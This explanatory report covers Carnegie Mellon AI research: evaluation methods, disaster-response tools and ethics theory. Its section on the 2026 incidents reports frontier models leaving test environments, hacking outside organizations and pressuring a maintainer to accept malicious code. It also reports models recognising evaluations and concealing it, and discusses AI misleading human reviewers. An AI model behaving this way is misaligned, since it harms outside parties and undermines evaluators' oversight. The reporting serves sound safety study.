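The next step is to test the tool on existing data. The county has the tool rank 1,000 past applicants using records that leave out what happened to them afterward. Suppose 300 of them went to the hospital within a year. Turning away 200 applicants at random would have excluded about 60 of those 300. If the tool's bottom 200 includes only 20, it does much better than a lottery. The county can also look at who those 20 were. If 15 had rarely used public services before, the tool is probably treating a lack of records as a sign of good health.

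This kind of test is quick and harms nobody, but the outcomes in old records depend on past decisions about who got a bed. In a hypothetical group of 100 past applicants with the same heart condition, 8 of the 80 who got a bed went to the hospital, as did 10 of the 20 who didn't. The overall rate is 18%, but the rate among those without a bed is 50%. A tool that learned the 18% figure would rank people with this condition too low because the beds had helped. An analyst could use the 50% figure instead, but only if the two groups were otherwise alike. If caseworkers had given beds to the sickest people first, even 50% would be too low.

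In the third phase, technical experts and people who know the field try to make the tool fail. A caseworker might enter someone whose records are split between two spellings of a name, or someone whose hospital stays were all in another state. A shelter worker might ask what happens to a woman who won't give her last address because a violent partner lives there. These testers find specific failures that the county can fix before anyone is hurt. But they can't tell from their results how common a failure is, so a mistake that took a day to find might affect one applicant in ten or one in 100,000.

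Field testing measures what happens when people use the tool. The county might first have it rank applicants without showing caseworkers the results, then let some caseworkers use it for a few months. The pilot could show whether caseworkers follow the rankings, whether applicants accept the beds they are offered and, eventually, whether fewer applicants go to the hospital. The pilot needs staff time, a fair way to choose who takes part and someone with the authority to stop it.

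A pilot can easily miss rare mistakes. If the tool makes a disastrous error once in 1,000 cases, a pilot with 200 people has about an 82% chance of seeing none. After n independent cases without a failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). For 200 people, that is 1.5%. To show that failures happen less than once in a million cases, the county would need about three million cases without a failure. A company can collect that many for a spam filter, but nobody can for an error that might kill thousands of people.

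NIST combined the last three kinds of test in its own pilot, ARIA 0.1, and tried to combine the results into a single index. NIST says it still needs to account for the uncertainty in each measurement when calculating that index. This matters to anyone who would use such a score to choose between products, because a difference between 80 and 84 may reflect only measurement uncertainty.

### What the researchers have measured

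Two studies illustrate the range of work by AIMSEC's faculty. In the first, Krishnan and Rema Padman, who works on health care data, helped develop a method to improve the reasoning of small AI models, which a rural hospital could afford to run. The method compares a small model's reasoning about a patient with a better example, then turns the differences into advice for later cases. With this method, small models reached up to 86% of a large model's performance on clinical tasks, according to AIMSEC.

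The 86% measures the small model's performance relative to the large model's, not its accuracy. If the large model were right in 90 cases out of 100, a small model at 86% of that level would be right in about 77 and make 13 more mistakes. "Up to" means that this was the best result. Whether a hospital should accept 13 more mistakes depends on what they are and on what its doctors would do without the model. This is again Ghani's question about the consequences of errors.

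The second study, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), had ten security professionals and several AI agents search for weaknesses in a large university's live network of about 8,000 computers. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine real vulnerabilities, and 82% of its reports were valid, which implies about two false alarms. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 an hour for a professional.

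Most of the study's team was at Stanford. Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, who are on AIMSEC's faculty, took part, but the study is not an AIMSEC project. Both are affiliated with Gray Swan AI, an AI security company, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. The study covers one network and ten people, and AI agents have improved a lot since 2025. Still, a live network is a more realistic test than the puzzles evaluators often use. The price suggests that organizations that can't afford a professional test may soon be able to buy an automated one, and that criminals may be able to buy one too.

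In September 2026 AIMSEC released MARS, an open-source test environment meant to work with any model. If other laboratories adopt it, they will be able to repeat one another's tests, which Feffer and colleagues had found hard to do from companies' public reports.

### AI agents and the 2026 break-ins

In the autumn of 2026, the center focused mainly on AI agents. On October 22 and 23, it and Microsoft Research held a workshop for 120 people from universities, companies, civil society and government. According to AIMSEC, the workshop aimed to define shared standards and methods for evaluating and governing agents.

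Agents are harder to test than software that only ranks people, partly because small errors add up. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, will finish a 100-step task without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Evaluators also have to check how an agent got its result. If the county replaced its ranking tool with an agent that emails landlords, books beds and updates files, the agent might find everyone a bed by promising landlords money the county doesn't have.

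A realistic test of that agent would let it send emails, but a confused agent might then write to real landlords. If the landlords were invented, the county would learn less about how the agent behaves in practice. Laboratories that test frontier models for hacking ability face the same dilemma with much more at stake, and in the summer of 2026 several of them disclosed that their tests had gone wrong.

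In an August 2026 letter to the speaker, 19 members of the House described incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI had meant to test a model without internet access. The model reportedly used an unknown security flaw to get out of its test environment, went undetected for days and carried out a sophisticated attack on another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had left the test environment and hacked another organization, which it had failed to notice for months. The letter called for public hearings with the companies' chief executives. Summer Lee, whose district includes Carnegie Mellon, signed the letter. She had welcomed NIST's award to AIMSEC two years earlier.

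The third case happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and put pressure on its maintainer. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted but treated the incident as serious.

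AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did then for cybersecurity tests, so this model didn't have to escape from anything. The institute has since stopped leaving access on for these tests. A safer test environment would probably have prevented the incident, but it would not have changed the model's disposition to act this way.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied that willingness in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* by putting the model into simulated copies of the original test. It often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. An evaluator therefore can't safely dismiss bad behavior in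 a test on the grounds that the model thought nobody was real, because Mythos 5 had reasoned the same way when the people were real.

Errors in the test can also cause trouble. In one case from AISI's research on cheating, the institute accidentally set up an impossible cybersecurity task. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's test systems. This set off a security alert but caused no damage.

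US agencies led by the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency responded on October 16, 2026, by recommending stronger controls on test environments and independent testing of frontier systems. Companies don't have to follow the guidance, which Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the government's most detailed on securing these environments.

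### A proposed network of testing sites

AIMSEC published its own proposal nine days before that guidance came out. *A National Federated Agentic Cyber Range*, by Krishnan, Eric Heim of the Software Engineering Institute and Vyas Sekar, a professor who works on network security, calls for a national network of accredited testing sites. A cyber range is an isolated computer network where people can practice attacks and defenses without endangering other systems. "Federated" means the sites would remain separate but follow shared rules.

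According to AIMSEC, the sites would evaluate software safely, including for organizations that can't afford to have it tested. Verified findings would then go into channels such as VINCE, a platform the CERT Coordination Center uses to help researchers and software makers deal with newly discovered flaws. The proposal therefore includes more preventive work than the AI response team Krishnan recommended to Congress in 2023.

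The county could use such a site to test its housing system. It would send the site a copy with invented residents in place of real ones, and AI agents would search the copy for weaknesses. Because agents raise false alarms, the site's staff would confirm that a flaw was real before reporting it through VINCE. The company that made the software could then repair it for every county that had bought it.

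The case for sharing sites is mostly about cost. Carnegie Mellon University had already argued that only big companies can afford professional red teams, and that even they might test their networks only once or twice a year. At the hourly rates from the ARTEMIS study, 40 hours of testing would cost about $720 with an agent and $2,400 with a professional. But a site would also have to pay for the isolated network, copying each customer's systems and people to check the results, which could easily cost more than the agents. AIMSEC's summary of the memo does not give a price for the network or identify who would pay for it.

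The summary doesn't set out the shared rules either. Judging by the incidents, they would have to cover whether a site may connect to the internet, who watches the agents while they work, when to stop a test, and how soon to tell an outside organization that an agent has reached its systems. Accreditation could also give sites a reason to follow the October guidance, since a site that ignored it could lose its status. But a weak accreditor would make things worse, because a network spreads powerful attack tools to more places and an agent needs only one badly secured site to get out.

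Carnegie Mellon, which runs CERT, would probably benefit if the government adopted the plan. Meanwhile, the government has been building its own process, a classified system for testing models that a 2026 federal order assigns jointly to CISA, the Treasury Department and the National Security Agency. NIST, AIMSEC's main federal partner, is not one of the three, so it may have less influence over these tests than AIMSEC's founders would have expected in 2024. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that CISA has lost a third of its staff.

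### Models that suspect a test

Even a secure and well-funded site would have trouble testing models that can detect a test. A language model may detect one from its instructions and surroundings, for example if a company's network has no customers or a dilemma looks too neat to be real. The county's ranking tool can't do this because it only turns records into scores.

AI models now commonly suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 96% of cases. A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI had found earlier in the year that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the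 time but disclosed that it knew in only 2.3% of interactions.

These figures measure suspicion, and a model that suspects a test may still behave as it would otherwise. Anthropic has tried to measure the effect on behavior more directly by examining Mythos 5.2's internal workings. In 43% of its automated audits, it found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changes, or even whether it gets better or worse.

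This effect could lead evaluators to greatly underestimate how often a model misbehaves. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test 96% of the time during evaluation, evaluators will measure a rate of about 1.4% (0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10%). If it never suspects a test in ordinary use, the real rate will be 10%, about seven times as high. Running more tests of the same kind would make evaluators more confident in the 1.4% figure without correcting it.

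Scores can also be too high, because a model that thinks its targets are simulated may attack when it would otherwise hold back, so evaluators can't simply adjust every score upward. They could compare the model's behavior in tests it finds more and less convincing, or examine records of its ordinary work, where it has less reason to suspect a test. The second approach amounts to AIMSEC's field testing, and for the most dangerous abilities it comes too late to prevent the first accident.

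## AI for public-health and disaster decisions

In the first days after a hurricane, emergency managers have to decide which roads to clear and where to send rescuers, often before anyone has seen most of the damage. The NSF AI Institute for Societal Decision Making (AI-SDM) develops AI to help them, and to help health officials with problems such as where to send vaccines. It works mostly on storms, floods and epidemics rather than disasters that AI itself might cause.

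The institute's federal grant supports 30 senior researchers under Aarti Singh's direction. AI-SDM's *Student Onboarding Handbook* (2025) lists 14 of them at Carnegie Mellon. The others work at partners including Harvard, Boston Children's Hospital, Penn State and MITRE.

The institute's premise is that an AI adviser helps only if its designers also understand how people make decisions. An accurate flood forecast is little use to a family that ignores it because the last three warnings were false alarms. According to Aupperlee and Kish, Singh argued when the institute opened that AI researchers and social scientists therefore had to work together.

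### Causes, habits and trust

An official choosing between two actions needs to know what each would change, but ordinary statistics can mislead. Counties that send the most evacuation warnings may also have the most storm deaths because they face the worst storms. Causal inference means estimating what would happen if the official acted differently. A counterfactual question is about a past case, such as whether fewer people would have died if one county had sent its warning six hours earlier.

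Kun Zhang and Peter Spirtes, two Carnegie Mellon philosophers, lead this work. Both specialize in causal discovery, which uses patterns in data to narrow down what could be causing what. Suppose missed clinic appointments rise with heavy rain and with road closures. If missed appointments don't vary with rainfall among days with the same number of closures, rain probably keeps patients away by closing roads, and clearing the roads would help. The conclusion could be wrong if the data leave out something important, such as power cuts. Zhang is working on ways to detect such hidden causes. Carnegie Mellon's *AI & Societal Issues* reports that the institute's researchers are applying causal discovery to climate analysis and to people's decisions about vaccination and giving blood.

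Cleotilde Gonzalez and Penn State's Christopher Dancy build cognitive models, programs that imitate how people decide, including their typical mistakes. In Gonzalez's theory of instance-based learning, people choose by recalling how similar situations turned out, and recent or frequent ones come to mind most easily. A manager whose last few evacuations proved unnecessary may therefore wait too long to order the next. A designer who expects this could show the manager older storms alongside the forecast.

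Paul Lehner of MITRE studies why organizations accept or reject AI advice. When the institute opened, MITRE cited its survey with the Harris Poll, in which only 48% of Americans considered AI safe and secure. Other researchers at the institute work on combining forecasts from people and AI, and on allocating scarce resources when officials don't know enough to be sure of the best choice.

### Who gets a home visit?

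An invented example shows why allocation depends on human behavior. During a heat wave, a health department can make 100 home visits to elderly people. In Northside, 30% of elderly residents would be hospitalized without help, but only 20% would open the door to a nurse they don't know. In Southside, 15% would be hospitalized without help and 80% would open the door. In this example, a nurse who gets inside always prevents the hospital stay.

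Software that ranks people only by risk would send every nurse to Northside and prevent 6 hospital stays (100 × 0.20 × 0.30). Sending them all to Southside would prevent 12 (100 × 0.80 × 0.15), but then no nurses would go to the people at highest risk, because those people distrust strangers.

A nurse from the neighborhood might raise Northside's rate to 60%, or might make no difference. If both are equally likely, 100 visits there would prevent either 18 hospital stays or 6, an average of 12. The department does better by trying 20 visits there first. If most people open the door, it makes the other 80 visits in Northside, and if not, in Southside.

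| Invented example: plan for 100 visits | Hospital stays prevented, on average |
|---|---|
| All in Northside, with an unfamiliar nurse | 6 |
| All in Southside | 12 |
| All in Northside, with a local nurse | 12 |
| 20 in Northside with a local nurse, then decide | 14.4 |

Researchers call the trial "exploration", which means using some resources to learn how to choose better later. AI-SDM's researchers study exploration in reinforcement learning, where software improves by trying actions and observing the results. Exploration works only if there is time to learn, and a two-day heat wave may be too short.

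Milind Tambe, a Harvard computer scientist who takes part in the institute, had tested a similar idea before it opened. The Indian nonprofit ARMMAN sends recorded health advice to pregnant women and new mothers. Many stop listening, and its staff can phone only some of them. Tambe and colleagues wrote software that ranked women by how much a call was likely to change their listening, and tested it in a seven-week study of 23,003 women. The calls it chose cut the decline in listening by about 30%. This is good evidence that the ranking made better use of staff time, but the study measured only listening, and some women may be unable to follow the advice they hear.

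### Mapping hurricane damage

The institute's best-documented disaster tool is CLARKE, which Robin Murphy's group at Texas A&M built to assess damage from drone images. At recent disasters, drone teams collected between 47 and 369 gigabytes of images a day. They often had to carry the data to decision makers by hand, and specialists could not examine all of it in time.

*Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) describes how the building-damage tool works. An existing map supplies the outline of each building. The model assigns a damage level to every pixel, then combines the levels inside each outline into one rating. If an outline is a few yards off, the rating may include the lawn instead of the building. Poorly aligned outlines reduced performance by at least 39%, so people had to correct them by hand.

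To train and test the model, 130 people labeled 21,716 buildings in images from ten disasters. The researchers trained eight versions on six of the disasters and tested them on the other four, which included hurricanes, a wildfire and a tornado outbreak. This is a sensible test because the next disaster will also be new to the model.

The best version had a "macro F1" score of 0.554, against 0.175 for random guessing. For each damage category, an F1 score combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of the buildings in that category that it finds. If 120 houses are destroyed and the model labels 100 houses "destroyed", 60 of them correctly, its F1 score for that category is about 0.55. Macro F1 is the average across all five categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones. The model does much better than chance, but it still makes many mistakes that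 someone would have to catch.

Florida's state drone team supplied images after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. The model rated 222 buildings in one rural county after Debby and 193 in two others after Helene, taking about 18 minutes in all. Members of the research team ran it remotely and checked every result before sending it to emergency managers. Manzini and Gottron report in *AI Decision Support for Rapid Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* that Pennsylvania's emergency agency also received assessments that year.

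Manzini says CLARKE delivers in minutes what used to take 18 to 24 hours (Texas A&M Stories, *Texas A&M disaster-response AI gains national recognition, expanded use among emergency responders*, 2026). But the 18-minute figure covers only the model's computing time, and slow wireless connections delayed both the images and the results. Manzini and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no meaningful measure yet of the system's effect on the disaster response, so although the deployments show that agencies could get damage ratings quickly, they don't show that help reached anyone sooner.

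Accuracy is also hard to define because people don't always agree about the damage. In earlier work, the team found that labels based on drone images differed significantly from those based on satellite images. Labels based on aerial images can also conflict with what inspectors find on the ground. The researchers are now comparing drone data with federal inspections after Hurricane Ian.

The institute's other disaster tools are less advanced:

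| Disaster tool | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| CLARKE's damage maps | Used after two hurricanes in 2024, with researchers checking the results |
| Routes around damaged roads | Tried in tabletop exercises, where Florida's emergency managers liked them |
| Reports on where people are moving | In development with Meta |
| Estimates of how far to trust each damage rating | Still at the research stage |

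By November 2026, 125 responders from 63 agencies had trained on CLARKE, but training is weak evidence of use. Of the first 91 people trained, 21 answered a survey afterwards. Nine expected to use the system in the 2025 hurricane season, eleven said maybe and one said no.

The reports on population movement could help officials see whether people are obeying an evacuation order. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Meta Partner To Develop AI Tools for Emergency Response* describes a plan to combine Meta's data on movement and connectivity with satellite images, and to evaluate the tools during disasters in 2026. Evaluators should check whether a neighborhood that has lost its phone signal looks the same in the data as one that everybody has left. Mistaking a lost signal for an evacuation could keep rescuers away from the people who most need them.

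### When people follow bad advice

Overreliance means following AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. Suppose software rates 100 damaged houses and gets 80 right. A manager working alone would get 70 right, including 12 of the 20 that the software gets wrong. If the manager overrules the software on only those 12 houses, they get 92 right together, more than either would alone. The institute calls this complementarity. But if the manager also overrules 15 correct ratings, the total falls to 77, three fewer than if the manager had accepted every rating.

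Research outside the institute suggests that people are bad at knowing when to overrule AI. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues at MIT pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were better at the task than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. If that pattern holds, human review could become less useful as AI improves, even though the remaining mistakes may be more serious.

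Emergencies may make overreliance worse. In an experiment published in 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech had a robot guide people to a room, then set off a fire alarm and filled the hallway with artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot when it directed them to an exit, although half had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. The sample was small and the emergency was simulated, but the participants who had seen the robot fail had better evidence that it was unreliable than most emergency managers will have about their software.

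Emergency managers mostly didn't worry about CLARKE's errors, though its developers had expected them to. During training, practitioners asked only one question about how the researchers had evaluated the model. They cared more about whether its output would fit the maps and spreadsheets they already used. In tabletop exercises in Florida, emergency managers would accept 50% accuracy if they got the results within a day, according to Data-Smart City Solutions' *How AI Helps Cities Manage Disaster Response Data*.

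That choice can be reasonable, but as in Ghani's job-training example, it depends on which mistakes the model makes. A map that confuses minor and major damage may still show which neighborhood to visit first, while one that marks destroyed houses as undamaged could send crews to the wrong town.

So far the researchers have limited the danger with their own checks. They consider this unsustainable because they may not be available in a future disaster, and they want agencies to be able to run the system without them. Manzini and Gottron report that it can now run on an ordinary laptop without an internet connection. This helps where a storm has knocked out the network, but it also makes it easier to use the maps without an expert's review. Manzini and colleagues want future models to warn users when errors are likely, which would help if people heeded the warnings.

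The institute could test this cheaply in the exercises it already runs. Researchers could put known errors into some of the damage maps, add warnings to half of the flawed maps, and count how often managers sent crews to the wrong place. The results would be more useful than another survey asking whether managers like the tool. They would also be a check on the institute's goal of getting AI-assisted decisions widely accepted, since people can accept a tool for bad reasons.

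Patients face a similar problem when they ask a chatbot for medical advice. In a June 2026 article for The Conversation, Gretchen Chapman, a psychologist who studies health decisions for the institute, explored why people defer to chatbots. Carnegie Mellon University's *National/Local News* lists the article among the institute's recent work.

### Funding through 2028

NSF reviews the institute's work, usually at the end of May, before releasing each year's $4 million. A visiting team examines the institute's annual report, looks at research posters and talks to students without the senior researchers present.

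The grant's fourth year runs from June 2026 to May 2027. By the end of it, NSF will have provided about $16 million of the $20 million it committed in 2023, if the institute has passed every review. The result of the 2026 review is not readily available, but the institute has probably kept its funding, since it announced its partnership with Meta in June 2026 and was still reporting new work in late November.

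The final installment, due in 2027, is less certain because NSF's budget has become unpredictable. The agency withheld $1.4 billion that Congress had meant for research over the previous year, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). That was about a fifth of its main research budget. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, calculates that NSF's social science funding fell by 40% between the 2024 and 2026 fiscal years, although the agency's total research account stayed the same. These figures are a concern for AI-SDM because it depends on social scientists, though they don't show a cut to the institute itself.

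Congress had not settled the next budget by early December. According to *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026), senators, unlike the House, had proposed a modest increase for NSF ahead of a December 11 deadline.

NSF also expects its AI institutes to find other support by the time their grants end, which for AI-SDM is May 2028. That may be difficult for disaster software, because the agencies that need it most urgently may need it for only a few weeks a year, but someone has to maintain it year-round. The announcement of the Meta partnership mentions data and AI models but not funding.

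### Disasters that AI might cause

Some of this research would also matter if AI were the source of the danger. Better ways to allocate vaccines and nurses would help in an epidemic whether the virus arose naturally or someone designed it with AI. A model that can detect unfamiliar situations would be safer in almost any important job.

Research on overreliance may be the most relevant, because many plans for controlling powerful AI systems require a person to approve the systems' most important actions. If people under time pressure approve nearly everything, this protection is much weaker than it appears. Experiments with emergency managers could help show how many decisions one person can review properly, and whether adding warnings or a second reviewer improves the review.

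The results might not fully apply to more capable systems. CLARKE makes mistakes but has no aims of its own, and a manager who doubts a rating can send someone to look at the house. A more capable system might do work that no person could check in time, and if it were trying to get a harmful action approved, it could choose whatever explanation the reviewer was most likely to believe. Lessons about spotting unintentional mistakes would then be less useful.

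Research on human judgment could also help such a system. AI-SDM's work on personalized messages aims in part to find opportunities where AI can "effectively influence human behavior". It wants to persuade people to leave before a flood or look after their health during pregnancy. But a good model of what makes people accept sound advice could also help a person or an AI system get them to accept bad advice.

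## Ethics research and public participation

A designer needs an account of what it means to help someone in order to tell sound persuasion from manipulation. Many ethics guidelines for AI don't offer one. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) cite a survey in which roughly half of the guidelines reviewed never mentioned producing a benefit. The paper tries to provide the missing account, and it is the most developed theory to come from the holders of the K&L Gates professorships.

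### The law firm's gift and the conferences

K&L Gates told reporters in 2016 that its $10 million gift was the largest any law firm had made to a college or university, according to TribLive's *K&L Gates gives $10M to CMU to study ethics of AI*. Above the Law's *One Biglaw Firm Wants To Be Ready For Our New Robot Overlords* (2016) reported that Carnegie Mellon had won a $750 million settlement in a patent lawsuit earlier that year and that the firm earned $210 million in fees from it, which makes the gift less than 5% of those fees.

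The first professors named to the two new posts were Illah Nourbakhsh, a roboticist, and Molly Wright Steenson, a professor of design (Carnegie Mellon University, 2018). London and Heidari came later. The university had planned a conference every two years, but Carnegie Mellon University's *Events & Community Engagement* lists the main ones in 2018, 2023 and 2025. During the pandemic the initiative held online talks for the public instead, and in 2022 it asked students to help communities around Pittsburgh understand technology that affected them. It has also held smaller events, including the red-teaming workshop for NIST and a 2025 meeting in Cambridge, England, on the ethics of clinical trials.

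The first conference covered broad subjects such as trust between people and machines and who gets access to new technology (Simmons and Mattera, 2018, *Experts Discuss Ethical, Social and Policy Issues of Artificial Intelligence*). The March 2025 conference focused on governing generative AI, with sessions on government policy, companies' internal rules, and effects on schools, hospitals and jobs (Snyder, 2025, *Experts Tackle Generative AI Ethics and Governance at 2025 K&L Gates–CMU Conference*). Most of the discussion concerned present harms, but Zico Kolter, who heads the Machine Learning Department, told the audience that systems able to do a year of a person's work would bring a "mind-boggling array" of risks, and would do so sooner than people thought.

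The latest conference, on November 5, 2026, was about AI in medicine. The organizers wrote in the program, Carnegie Mellon University's *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, that enthusiasm had inflated expectations and that the quality of some research was in doubt. They invited John Halamka, who runs the Mayo Clinic's digital platform, to give the main talk. Other speakers included Mark Sendak, whose company helps hospitals choose and monitor AI products, and the bioethicist Matthew Liao, in a session on promoting benefit and avoiding harm.

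### When does an AI system benefit someone?

London and Heidari build on the work of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who judge how well off people are by what they are able to do and be. Owning a book doesn't make someone able to read it. They also need eyesight, knowledge of the language and a society that lets them read. In the paper's notation, a person turns resources (x) into a way of living (b), given their own characteristics (c) and the conditions of their society (s):

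b = f(x; s, c)

Here f is the way the person uses what they have. All the ways of living within the person's reach make up a set called Q, and two groups within it matter most:

- **Q\***, or "real freedom", contains the ways of living that keep the person above a minimum on every basic capability. Nussbaum lists ten capabilities, including life, bodily health, affiliation with other people and control over one's environment.
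- **M** contains the best ways of living by the person's own considered goals. London and Heidari rate each option separately on each goal and don't add the ratings together, because they doubt that everything in a life can be traded on a single scale. An option belongs to M unless another one is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one.

They then set two conditions that an AI system must meet for its effect on a person to be morally permissible:

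1. A person who had some real freedom before must still have some afterwards. In other words, Q\* must not become empty.
2. For every option in M, the person must still have an option that is at least as good on every one of their goals.

A system can meet both conditions and still be useless. To provide a *meaningful* benefit, it must improve either the person's real freedom or their ability to pursue their own goals, and it must replace anything it takes away with something at least as good. A smart speaker that plays music without a phone gives its owner a new option, but that option is trivial for most people.

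One of the paper's examples is a device that monitors an older adult. Suppose Ruth, who is 82 and lives alone, cares most about privacy and contact with her family. Her daughter installs cameras that Ruth can't turn off and a screen on which the family calls every evening. The ratings are invented, and every option meets the basic minimum for safety.

| Ruth's options | Privacy (out of 10) | Family contact (out of 10) | Still available with the cameras? |
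|---|---|---|---|
| At home, no cameras | 9 | 4 | No |
| At home, daily visits, no cameras | 6 | 7 | No |
| Living with her daughter | 2 | 9 | Yes |
| At home with cameras and screen | 5 | 9 | Yes, new |

The cameras fail the second condition because Ruth no longer has any option that gives her as much privacy as she had before. They would still look like the best choice if the daughter added up the ratings, with 14 points against 13 for either of the first two options. With an off switch, the same cameras would be a meaningful benefit, because Ruth would keep all her old options and gain one that offers as much family contact as moving in with her daughter and more privacy.

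London and Heidari also distinguish five ways of wronging a person, which people often lump together as "bias" or "harm":

| Wrong | How it could happen to Ruth |
|---|---|
| Unjustified paternalism | Her daughter puts safety first, although Ruth has thought about it and prefers privacy |
| Coercion | Her daughter threatens to stop helping with groceries if Ruth refuses the cameras |
| Deception | Her daughter hides the fact that the cameras record sound |
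| Exploitation | The manufacturer profits from the recordings and gives Ruth no fair share |
| Domination | A relative uses the recordings to control whom Ruth sees, whatever Ruth wants |

These distinctions are useful because each wrong needs a different remedy. Telling Ruth about the microphones would end the deception but not the threat. Overruling someone can occasionally be justified, as when a man pulls a distracted friend off the wrong train. He knows where the friend wants to go, the friend has missed a fact, there is no time to explain, and the pull does less harm than the mistake would. A daughter who has weeks to discuss cameras has time to explain, so this justification doesn't apply to her.

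The theory has a problem when a system allocates something scarce. Suppose a county replaces its housing tool with a more accurate one, which gives 50 beds to people in greater danger. Fifty others lose the beds they would have had, and some of them may have no safe way to live. The county has then violated the first condition, even though keeping the old tool would have left people in greater danger outside. Taken strictly, the conditions would block almost any reform of a waiting list.

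London and Heidari's best reply is that they never meant to settle whose claim comes first, which they treat as a question of justice that their model leaves open. The conditions would then identify who suffers a serious loss, and a separate theory would be needed to judge whether that loss is fair. This is still useful because it keeps officials from treating a lost bed and a longer form as the same kind of loss. But it means the conditions can't be strict requirements for every system, as the paper says they are, and they work best for products that serve one person at a time.

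The two also argue that systems meeting their conditions would be safer against both catastrophes and everyday harms. That may be true, but the theory describes such a system without explaining how to build one. They leave it to later researchers to test whether designers who use the theory make better products.

### Asking the public what to build

Designers can't apply the second condition unless they know what people value. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, has worked on ways to ask them. Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Particip-AI*, a project that Sap took part in and the Block Center helped fund, surveyed 295 people in the United States. The researchers recruited them online and aimed for a balance of ages and ethnic groups. The survey had four steps:

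1. **Imagine uses.** Participants read about a system like today's chatbots and a far more capable one five to ten years away. They listed tasks for each, then picked the task that AI would change most.
2. **Consider building it.** They described the benefits, the harm from misuse and the harm from poor performance, said who would be affected, and rated how large each effect would be.
3. **Consider not building it.** They did the same for a world in which nobody ever used AI for that task.
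4. **Decide.** They said whether developers should build it, how sure they were and whether others would agree.

The third step is unusual because risk assessments often ignore what people lose if a product never exists. One participant, who wanted AI to translate for immigrants, worried that immigrants would struggle to get help without it, but also thought more people would try to learn the local language. Others thought that people would keep their jobs if the AI were not built.

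In the end, 83% thought developers should build the use they had picked. Participants were more interested in everyday life, medicine and education than in business, and most opposed to uses that affect work. When asked about misuse, they most often mentioned social and psychological harm, such as manipulation and misinformation. About 6%, or 17 people, mentioned human extinction, which the question didn't suggest.

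Mun and colleagues then tested which ratings best predicted the final decision. A larger number, positive or negative, means a stronger link:

| Participants' rating of | Link with wanting it built |
|---|---|
| Harm of not building it | +0.27 |
| Benefit of not building it | −0.20 |
| Benefit of building it | +0.16 |
| Harm from poor performance | −0.12 (could be chance) |
| Harm from misuse | −0.08 (could be chance) |

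This suggests that a survey asking only about the dangers of a new system would miss much of what drives people's opinions. The finding doesn't prove that thinking about the alternative changed anyone's mind. Of the people who rejected their chosen use, more than half also thought the technology shouldn't exist, compared with about 14% of all participants, so some may have started out against AI and rated everything to match. Participants also answered the questions about not building just before they decided, which could have given those questions extra weight.

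The 83% is weak evidence of public support for AI in general, because people were judging ideas they had come up with themselves. In *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by choosing ten uses in advance, including an AI lawyer and a source of medical advice. People were more negative about professional uses than personal ones, and disagreed more about the professional ones. Those who found a use unacceptable were more likely to argue from a rule than to weigh harms and benefits. Someone who believes a machine should never act as a lawyer might find it hard to express this in a survey that asks mainly for lists of harms and benefits.

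### Failure cards for a housing tool

In *AI Failure Cards*, Tang, Zhi and colleagues (2024) asked people about a system that had already been used to turn them away, which is harder than asking about an imaginary one. The system ranks homeless people for housing. Hong Shen led the project, and the Block Center partly funded it. The researchers don't name the county, but it is almost certainly Allegheny, since they all lived in the county that used the tool.

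The tool estimates how likely three things are over the next year if a person stays homeless: more than four emergency room visits, a psychiatric hospital stay paid for by Medicaid, and a jail booking. A higher risk moves the person up the waiting list. Staff can use a different assessment based on people's own answers, but the county generally discourages this.

Two local service providers, who became coauthors, collected 45 real cases in which the tool seemed to have harmed someone. The team sorted these into seven kinds of failure and drew a short comic about each, because many homeless participants had trouble reading. The comics covered these problems:

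- A good prediction doesn't always lead to a good decision.
- The tool measures a poor stand-in for what matters.
- The tool learned from people unlike the applicant.
- Some events in people's lives are too hard to predict.
- The tool works worse for some groups than for others.
- Applicants have no real way to appeal.
- People may change their behavior to get a better score.

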